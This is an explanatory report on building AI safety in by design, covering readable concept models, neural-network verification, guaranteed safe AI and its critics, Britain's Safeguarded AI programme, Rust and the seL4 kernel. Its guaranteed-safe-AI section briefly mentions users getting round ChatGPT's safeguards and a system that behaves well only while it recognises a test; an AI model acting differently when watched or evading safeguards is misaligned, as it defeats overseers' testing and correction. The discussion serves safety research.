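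The evidence for Steerling is thinner. To limit leakage, the team often replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels during pretraining. They also measured the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction training on a scale where lower is better. This measure would not detect a "sports" concept that contains hidden information about gender, an example that Madsen and colleagues themselves use to explain leakage.

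### Whether the labels mean what they say

A language model wrote the names of Steerling's concepts, and it could easily have given a plausible name to a meaningless group of tags. To check, Madsen and colleagues showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. The participants named the concept themselves and said whether the words formed a recognisable one. They gave 303 responses covering 100 concepts, and rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses, a borderline one in 27 percent, and noise in 17 percent.

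Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters were not approving every plausible name.

This is decent evidence that the names suit the word lists, though 34 of 33,732 concepts is a small sample. However, the words came from the training text, not the finished model, and a name can describe a set of passages well even if the model uses the matching concept for something else. To check the model itself, the team had another language model compare each concept's name with the words the concept most favours. The average score was 3.8 out of 5 after instruction training.

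A more demanding test is to change a concept and see whether the model's behaviour changes as its label suggests. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on Steerling-8B with 400 short patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model recognised only 51 of the hazards. The researchers then edited the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In the physician-written cases, the best setting corrected 17 of the 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Editing random concepts worked no worse. Oddly, the best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which suggests that the edits merely disturbed the model.

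The result is discouraging but may be out of date. The test appeared in March 2026, five months before the Guide Labs paper, and it is unclear which version of Steerling it used. Guide Labs had also found that its pretrained model responded poorly to such edits, and that about a third of concepts never activated, however strong the edit. Guide Labs later trained the model to respond better, which raised the average presence of the target concept in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to near-zero values in 99.92 percent of concept activity. But a design that uses 32 of 33,732 concepts should leave nearly all of them at zero, so that figure alone is weak evidence for their explanation.

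The researchers had more success with post-hoc methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary opaque model. Pushing its internal state in a direction associated with correct detections fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled only 4 of 65 correct detections. A simple classifier that read the internal state ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98 percent of the time, so it might work as a separate alarm. That figure is probably too high, because a physician wrote most of the hazardous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised where a case came from would score about 83 percent.

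### Making more of the network readable

A concept bottleneck makes only the end of the computation readable. In Steerling, a conventional network containing most of the model's weights still determines how active each concept is, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand that network. Other designs make more of the computation readable, but most of those models have been much smaller.

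The Backpack model, which Gao and colleagues include in their survey, gives every word several fixed vectors that roughly correspond to its different senses. The surrounding text determines only how much weight each vector gets, and the model adds the weighted vectors to make its prediction. An engineer can therefore edit the vector for one sense of "bank" and know how the edit enters the sum. John Hewitt and colleagues trained a Backpack with 170 million parameters in 2023, about a fiftieth of Steerling's size.

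Another approach is to train sparse networks. In an ordinary network, nearly everything connects to everything else, so nobody can follow a single line of computation. Weight-sparse training forces most connection weights to zero, in the hope that the remaining connections form circuits small enough to trace. OpenAI researchers who tried this in 2025 could trace how a model closed a quotation mark in computer code, but had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists related methods that apply sparsity instead to a model's features or to its attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words.

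Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace simple weights with curves that people can plot and sometimes turn into a formula. According to Gao and colleagues, they take a lot of computing power to run, and they become unstable and less accurate than standard networks as they grow. Codebook models, which build their internal state from a limited set of learned codes, need no human labels, but researchers have tested them only on fairly small language models.

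Mixture-of-experts models have scaled furthest. A router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which leaves a record of the token's path. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, uses this design and has 671 billion weights. But developers mostly use the design to save compute, and a record that a token went to expert 41 explains very little unless somebody knows what that expert does.

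### Whether readable models help people catch errors

EU law requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent, partly on the assumption that people who can see how a system works will notice its mistakes. Controlled experiments give this assumption only limited support.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 people. The models gave identical predictions, but only some participants could see how they worked. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. They were no better at following its predictions when they should have, and transparency made people worse at spotting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overloaded them.

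*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a later experiment on predicting demand for bicycles. Average errors were about 109 with a transparent model and 116 with an opaque one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Neither experiment tested concept bottlenecks, which give people something they can correct. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 705 people in two studies. In one, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

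| What participants saw | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from having the model's answer. The differences between the three groups that received help were not statistically significant.

The items that the model got wrong matter most for safety. On the misleading emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the answer. The gain is useful but only just reached statistical significance, and the group that could also change the concepts showed no significant gain. The bird study found no significant difference of this kind either.

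People used the controls sensibly. In the bird study, they changed 33 percent of the concepts that the model got wrong and only 5 percent of those it got right. But about a third of participants in each study never changed anything. When these participants were excluded, accuracy on birds in the group with controls rose to 86 percent, significantly higher than with the answer alone. This may be because the people who used the controls were more careful, although excluding the others made no such difference in the email study.

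Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to verify, and people engage with them. Triage is hard, and a nurse can verify "short of breath" by looking at the patient. But the participants were paid volunteers who earned a bonus for accuracy and had only six concepts to consider. A nurse with a full waiting room would have less time to check concepts, and Steerling can use up to 160 of them for a single token.

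## Proving that an AI system meets a safety specification

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs nobody thought to try. A nurse who reads a model's concepts can check only one suggestion at a time, and testers can check a few thousand. Researchers can already prove narrow properties of fairly small neural networks. The most ambitious proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would extend such proofs from a network's output to its effects on the world.

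### A proof about a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and a single neuron:

y = max(0, 2a − b)

The neuron multiplies the inputs by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose *a* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and the specification requires *y* to be at most 1.2. Testers could try a million pairs of inputs and still not rule out a violation somewhere between them. The proof takes four steps:

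1. Since *a* lies in [0.4, 0.6], 2a lies in [0.8, 1.2].
2. Since *b* lies in [0.1, 0.3], −b lies in [−0.3, −0.1].
3. Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends, 2a − b lies in [0.5, 1.1].
4. Everything in that range is positive, so the neuron leaves it unchanged, and *y* lies in [0.5, 1.1].

So *y* never exceeds 1.2, whatever the inputs. A computer can repeat these steps for every neuron, layer by layer, and doing so takes little computing power even for a large network.

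Interval arithmetic loses information. For any *x* between 0 and 1, the expression max(0, x) − max(0, x) is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts each term in [0, 1] and treats the two as independent, so it calculates that the difference can range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. If the specification required the answer to be at most 0.5, this method could not prove it, even though it is true. The method is still sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property, but it leaves many true ones undecided.

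The lost precision adds up as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used plain intervals for some of the neurons inside a network and compared the final bounds with those from a tighter method. The bounds were practically identical in the shallowest networks, but in a network about three times as deep, the plain intervals made them off by more than 700, which is too imprecise to be useful.

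The tighter methods describe each neuron's range with straight-line functions of the original inputs. In the example, both terms then become *x*, and their difference is exactly 0. But a neuron whose total could be negative or positive has a bend at zero that no single line fits, so the verifier must enclose it between two lines, which again loses some precision. If the result is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into a case where the total is negative and a case where it is positive. With 50 such neurons there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion, although a good verifier can rule out most of them in large groups. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that settling these questions exactly is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

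### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. For each problem, a verifier has to prove the property or find an input that violates it before time runs out. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. The networks ranged from about 100 weights, in artificial logic puzzles that test the verifiers themselves, to 138 million, in an image classifier. The largest was about one-sixtieth the size of Steerling-8B, the readable language model from Guide Labs.

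The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on how much the inputs can vary. Some of the problems for the 138-million-weight classifier allow only a single pixel to change. *Veriphi* (2026) describes an attempt to verify a network of similar size (106 million weights) that plans cargo logistics for Airbus. The verifier took less than 3 seconds per problem on average, but it could prove for only four of ten sample problems that the plan would withstand 5 percent changes in the input.

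Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify. The competition included two that classify small pictures. Each has about 70,000 weights, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Steerling. To make verification feasible, their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced a standard component. The networks label only about 60 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, and the proofs cover changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel.

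A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify, which is the closest of these methods to safety by design. One network in the competition labelled 84 percent of its test pictures correctly, and for 66 percent of the pictures a verifier proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel could make the correct label wrong. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 percent of these pictures correctly, so training for verification greatly reduces accuracy.

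Text is also difficult because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ messages of ten tokens, and a verifier that could only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case. A verifier that examines the weights can avoid this in principle, but it still needs a mathematical description of the messages it should cover, and nobody has one for a category such as polite questions about chest pain.

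In one set of problems in the competition, researchers get around this by verifying only a small network that takes its input from a language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network, which has about 4,000 weights, uses them to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The researchers generate rewordings of a question, draw the smallest box that contains all of their numbers, and use a verifier to try to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Such a network could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot. But the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

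Verifiers are software, so they have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation, although the winner did so only once. The runner-up made no such errors, and its two creators wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers want every verifier to eventually output a proof that a much simpler program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

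Finding proofs is becoming easier, but it is much less clear how to state what they should prove. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, notes that formal verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. For example, whether a piece of medical advice is harmful depends on the patient who follows it, which makes harm harder to define mathematically than a change of 1/255 in a pixel.

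### Guaranteed safe AI

To prove that a system does no harm, somebody has to describe mathematically both harm and the surroundings in which it could occur. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing exactly this. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which it gets from three components:

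- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings and covers every future effect that matters to the specification;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable and which society should ideally settle by deliberation;
- a verifier, which shows by a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable that the system satisfies the specification *relative to the world model*.

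For the triage assistant, the hospital might want to prove that every patient whose true blood oxygen is below 90 percent gets one of the two most urgent levels. The assistant receives only the finger clip's reading, so the proof needs a world model that connects the reading to the true level. Suppose the model includes the assumption that a reading is never more than 2 points too high. Then every patient below 90 has a reading below 92, and a few lines of code can satisfy the specification by assigning one of the two most urgent levels to every patient with a reading below 92. If the clip reads 4 points too high on dark skin, the proof is still correct, but its assumption is false and some patients who are short of oxygen will wait.

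Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a selection of the levels.

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a black-box simulator; 3: a causal model that experts have fully audited; 4: a model proved to follow from the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
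| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: formal rules for a few limited properties; 6: formal rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 4: automated search for failures; 8: a search with known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound upper bound on the chance of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

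They consider a strong guarantee possible only with a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level for one component cannot make up for a low level in another. The proof about *y*, for example, is at level 10, but it has no world model, so nobody knows whether *y* being at most 1.2 is beneficial.

How much the world model has to contain depends on the task. One of their examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires that both programs do the same thing and that the new one has none of the security holes on a list. The world model is little more than a description of the permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities. Another example is an AI that diagnoses patients and recommends treatment. Its world model would have to describe the human body, in health and disease, and anything in the environment that might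 make someone ill. The translation task looks feasible soon, but nobody knows how to build the world model for diagnosis.

Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument for proving safety is that testing cannot justify enough confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can always miss an input that an attacker later finds, and a system that recognised a test could behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory. The comparison supports better theory more than it supports proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads and add a safety margin but don't prove that a bridge will stand.

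### When the world model is wrong

The oxygen example shows the main weakness of any such guarantee, and a simple bound shows how serious it is:

chance of harm ≤ proved bound + chance that the world model is wrong

The proof limits the probability of harm only if the world model is right. Suppose the hospital has proved that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million, and its experts think there is a 1 percent chance that the world model is wrong. The overall chance of serious harm could then be as high as 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1 percent. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely lower that limit, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve it.

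The real risk may be far below the 1 percent upper bound, because a model can be wrong in ways that hurt nobody. But the hospital can't claim a lower figure without further evidence from measurements and tests. It would need about 3 million accurate comparisons, all within the assumed limit, to show with 95 percent confidence that the finger clip's error exceeds that limit for fewer than one patient in a million. Even with a proof, then, the hospital still has to test the assumptions about the assistant's surroundings, rather than the assistant's behaviour.

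Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar bound for systems that act repeatedly. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a system that provably satisfies the specification will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per patient, the guarantee falls from 99.99 percent for a single patient to 37 percent over 10,000 patients.

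Engineers can reduce the doubt by making the world model more cautious. If the hospital assumes that readings may be up to 4 points too high, the code has to raise the urgency of everyone with a reading below 94. The guarantee then holds for more patients, but more healthy people take up urgent beds. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and readably, so they suggest a similar approach, in which the model allows each person a set of possible actions and the proof has to hold for all of them. But the set can't be too large. If it allows the nurse to overrule every urgent rating, no proof about the assistant can guarantee the patients' safety.

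They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reply, since a doctor can dispute "never more than 2 points too high" but can't dispute an assumption that nobody has written down. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, and can do so with an opaque model, while a verifier needs a model that people can audit and that covers everything the system might do.

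### What Dickson and Omohundro disagree about

Andrew Dickson published the most detailed critique of these ideas in 2024, aimed also at an earlier and bolder paper by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that a guarantee about a rough mathematical approximation of the world is not a guarantee about the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain design errors would not cause the software to fail, but not that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

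Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to come with a proof that its products are safe. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of a person would also have to start from detailed measurements of that person's body. AI may well get better at finding proofs, but Dickson sees little sign that it will soon supply the missing models and measurements.

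In a reply, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. He argued that engineers can design systems to be provably safe and discard designs for which they can't find a proof, so it doesn't matter that, as people often object, no method can verify every possible program. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models based on it. He expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026, which would make verified designs cheap.

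The forecast about theorem proving has held up well, but Dickson had already conceded that part of the problem. The appeal to physics does not help much either. Even if the equations are complete, nobody can solve them for a human body, so engineers rely on approximations, which are open to the same doubt.

The two are closer on narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much smaller claim than that every product is safe. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that it never skips the comparison without having to simulate a body. The machine would block the known dangerous sequences on the list, but not others that are missing from it.

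In the discussion that followed, Omohundro described his focus in similarly limited terms, as protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI. Such protection is valuable, but it is security in the sense that Zhao borrowed from Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety is harder to prove because engineers would have to describe everything the program could harm, not just the program and what an attacker can do to it. One participant pointed out that a series of ordinary requests might trigger a bug in a database on the other side of the world. If nobody has discovered the bug, no specification can mention it.

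Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no altered circuits or hidden defects. People who use an AI over the internet have even less to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. This would help with machines built that way, but not with equipment already in use.

### Hatfield-Dodds on weights, rounding and models

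Zac Hatfield-Dodds builds verification and testing tools. He maintains Hypothesis, which about a million developers use to test their software with randomly generated inputs. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

He considers even a small language model, with a few billion weights, far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The competition results support this, since the largest network had 138 million. He adds that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which in his view makes their conclusions irrelevant. That seems too strong. In the tiny network, the proved limit is 1.1 and the permitted one is 1.2, and rounding errors would be many orders of magnitude smaller than the gap. Rounding matters when the margin is small. Ladner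 and colleagues changed the competition's rules this year because a tolerance for rounding had allowed both a proof and a counterexample to the same property to count as correct.

He objects that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather have researchers list the threats they fear and examine each one directly. The bound above supports his objection whenever doubt about the model is much larger than the risk in the proof, which will usually be the case outside software. It doesn't support giving up on models altogether, because a team that examines threats directly also needs beliefs about how patients, nurses and finger clips behave, and will probably write fewer of them down.

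### What the incompleteness result covers

Some critics go further and argue that complete verification is impossible in principle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as does the proof that NIST announced in June. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros, which a very short program can print, and almost certainly high for the results of a million coin tosses, which need a program nearly as long as the list itself.

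Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the safety policy as a single string, *x*. He then proves that for any sound system of proof there is a limit on *n* beyond which it cannot prove any statement of this form:

*x* complies with the policy, and the complexity of *x* is greater than *n*

Suppose the proof system could prove such a statement for a very large *n*. Then someone could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and prints the *x* it mentions. The program has to contain the rules of the proof system and the number *n*, but *n* takes up only about log *n* bits, so for large *n* the program is shorter than *n* bits. Since the program prints *x*, the complexity of *x* is less than *n*, which contradicts the statement.

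The theorem is correct, but it implies much less about safety than the paper's title suggests. All of the difficulty comes from the claim about complexity, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 to be unprovable. Suppose the policy is that the triage assistant must output one of five levels. A nurse's note could be so long and irregular that *x* has enormous complexity, but a program could still confirm instantly that the output is one of the five, without proving how complex the note was. This policy is a counterexample to Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity.

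His practical advice still holds, because it doesn't depend on that conclusion. He recommends that a system attach a proof to each output and that a simple program check it, instead of characterising all acceptable behaviour in advance. This works only if such proofs exist for complex cases too. Dalrymple and colleagues would not object, since they also count a proof about a single output as a guarantee.

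### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a British programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has committed £59 million. David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author, designed the programme and ran it until early 2026.

The original plan, which Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, sets out, centred on a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within proven limits. Powerful AI models would do most of the work of building it:

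1. Some would help experts write a world model and a specification that people could audit.
2. Others would search for a proof that limits the chance of harm, and a separate program, itself verified, would check that proof.
3. A training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

Each part of the programme was meant to refute a common objection. The part on tools would show that people can specify safety in the real world. The part on machine learning would show that a provably safe system can compete with an ordinary one, and the part on applications would show that organisations would use such a system, for instance to balance a power grid or plan clinical trials.

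Dalrymple also had a political aim. He used a simple game-theoretic model to study when rival countries and companies would find it rational to use superhuman AI only inside such limits. In the model, agreement was possible if the research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than about 5 percent of the value of unrestricted ones along the way. A successful demonstration would persuade everyone that both conditions held.

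ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning part, with applications due by 1 October 2025. ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November, Dalrymple said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, because commercial progress would probably supply many of the capabilities it was meant to develop. He told colleagues he would most likely choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

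In early 2026, ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for power grids and similar physical systems, but let existing projects finish, including one on medicine supply chains. It explained that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper reduces risk only if people cannot bypass it. Once anyone can use an equally powerful model without one, a safe way of running a power grid is still useful, but it no longer restrains dangerous AI. In the same period, Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, also one of the 17 authors, took over as director.

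The new thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million went to the tools instead. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs of correctness, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build verified security products, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* adds that another team will attack the products with AI tools. The programme ends in late 2027.

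ARIA dropped the machine-learning part before it began, and nobody built the gatekeeper. The central claim of guaranteed safe AI, that a provably safe system can compete with an ordinary one, therefore remains untested. Losing the political aim damages the original plan more than the faster progress does, because better AI makes proofs easier to find but can't make rivals agree to wait for them.

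The new focus also avoids most of the modelling problem. A program is already a formal object, so a proof about it needs a much simpler world model than a proof about a patient or a power grid. However, the programme gives up the guarantee about the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he warns that this is no substitute for work on AI safety, since an AI that can write a verified firewall can also follow instructions to do something else. Ammann lists as a related open question how much the agents can contribute, which still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof from an untrustworthy agent, but if the agent also helped to write the specification, somebody still has to check it for omissions.

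## Ordinary software made safe by construction

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has now turned to conventional software. Such software is a good test of whether building safety in works better than repairing faults later, because programmers have tried both for decades. Google has published figures on what happened when it changed its approach to one kind of fault, the memory error.

### How a programming language rules out memory errors

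Suppose the software around the triage assistant reserves memory for a nurse's note of up to 500 characters, and the nurse pastes in 600. If the software is written in C or C++, the languages behind most operating systems, it may write the extra 100 characters over whatever comes next in memory, such as the patient's oxygen reading. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes take over the computer. Reading past the end of the reserved memory is also dangerous. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 exposed servers' secret keys because programmers had left one length check out of a popular encryption library.

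C leaves such checks to the programmer, but a memory-safe language such as Rust does them automatically. In Rust, every list has a known length. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, adds a comparison with that length before each access unless it can prove the access is always in range. If the 501st character doesn't fit, the program stops with an error and the oxygen reading stays intact.

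A program can also keep using a piece of memory after freeing it, when it may already hold another patient's data. Rust prevents this before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and Rust frees its memory when the owner's part of the program ends. Other parts can only borrow the data, and the compiler rejects the program if they could still be using it after the owner's part ends.

These checks are built in, because a team would have to rewrite the code to remove them, whereas it could switch off a tool that checks for memory errors afterwards. But Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" when it has to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware. The compiler also can't check whether a program serves its purpose. If someone reversed the oxygen rule, so that it raised the urgency of every patient whose oxygen was *above* 90 percent, the code would compile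 without an error.

### Android's memory errors since 2019

Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. In 2019, memory errors accounted for 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities, a little above the industry norm of 70 percent. Google (2022) reports that the number of these vulnerabilities fell from 223 that year to 85 in 2022, when they made up 36 percent of the total. The number rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many reports, but the share kept falling. Google (2024) put the share at 24 percent for 2024, with a projected 36 vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20 percent in 2025.

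The share fell although the old code stayed because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, roughly following an exponential curve:

share of flaws left after *t* years = e^(−t / average lifetime)

With the average lifetime of 2.5 years that Google uses for Android, five-year-old code has about 14 percent (e⁻²) as many flaws as new code. A large study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which would raise that figure to about one-third. Google also simulated a code base that doubles every six years and takes ten years to change languages. Memory errors fell steeply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

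The curve shows how fast people find flaws, and it excludes those not yet found. AI models have recently become very good at finding old flaws, so a burst of discoveries in Android's remaining C and C++ code could interrupt the decline.

Google cautioned in 2022 that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation. It had also introduced other protections, including more fuzzing (feeding a program random inputs to make it crash). But other projects used the same tools without seeing a similar shift. The total number of reported vulnerabilities stayed at around 20 a month until 2022, so other kinds must have become more common as memory errors declined, though these were usually less serious. In 2022, memory errors were about a third of the vulnerabilities but 86 percent of the critical ones.

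Comparing vulnerabilities per line of code is more direct. Vander Stoep counts one memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust rate is based on a single case, but its upper limit at 95 percent confidence is only about one per million. People have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, but that could hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

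The one vulnerability was in unsafe Rust, which makes up about 4 percent of the Rust code, and Google fixed it before release. An added safeguard would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it on many phones. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory, so an overflow causes a crash. Google therefore keeps such safeguards but no longer relies on them alone.

Built-in safety didn't slow the programmers down either. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Patching and fuzzing, by contrast, keep costing money as long as people add unsafe code.

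### The seL4 kernel

A proof can go further than a safe language and show that a program does exactly what its specification says. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges. A single bug there can do unlimited damage. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how they proved it correct:

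1. They wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically into a form that a proof assistant could process.
2. They wrote a more abstract specification of what the kernel should do, leaving out how.
3. They rewrote the prototype by hand in C to make it fast.
4. They proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows, with the proof assistant checking every step.

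Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces its access rules and that the compiled machine code matches the C, so users don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the hardware, the code that starts the machine and some hand-written assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C in an early version.

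*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the kernel's design and programming at two person-years. The proof took another 11 and research on the proof tools took nine, so the proof work took 20 person-years, ten times the effort of building the kernel. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. It is only slightly slower than an unverified equivalent, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message compared with 206.

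### What DARPA's red team could and could not do

DARPA, the American military's research agency, used seL4 in HACMS, a programme to protect vehicles from hackers. DARPA first gave a "red team" of professional attackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took over a small quadcopter in flight.

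The researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, largely in a memory-safe language they had designed for the purpose. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors, that it ignored any message without the right credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The red team got another six weeks with full access to the source code but failed to break in.

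For the next, harder test, the quadcopter had a second computer, on which seL4 kept two compartments separate. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera application. The researchers gave the red team complete control of the Linux compartment. The attackers destroyed the camera application, once in mid-flight, but could not leave the compartment or disrupt the flight. They also failed against a Boeing helicopter that ran similar software and was large enough for two pilots.

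The programme's own managers reported these results, and six weeks without a break-in doesn't prove that one is impossible. The rules also excluded physical access and hardware attacks, and jamming could still block messages. However, the attackers had broken into the original vehicles in the same amount of time, and few security products have been tested in such a direct before-and-after comparison.

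Fisher and colleagues conclude that engineers should write code and proof together and avoid verifying existing software. Programmers who know they will need a proof choose designs that are easier to verify, while anyone verifying old code must first work out what it was meant to do.

### Claude's proofs for existing libraries

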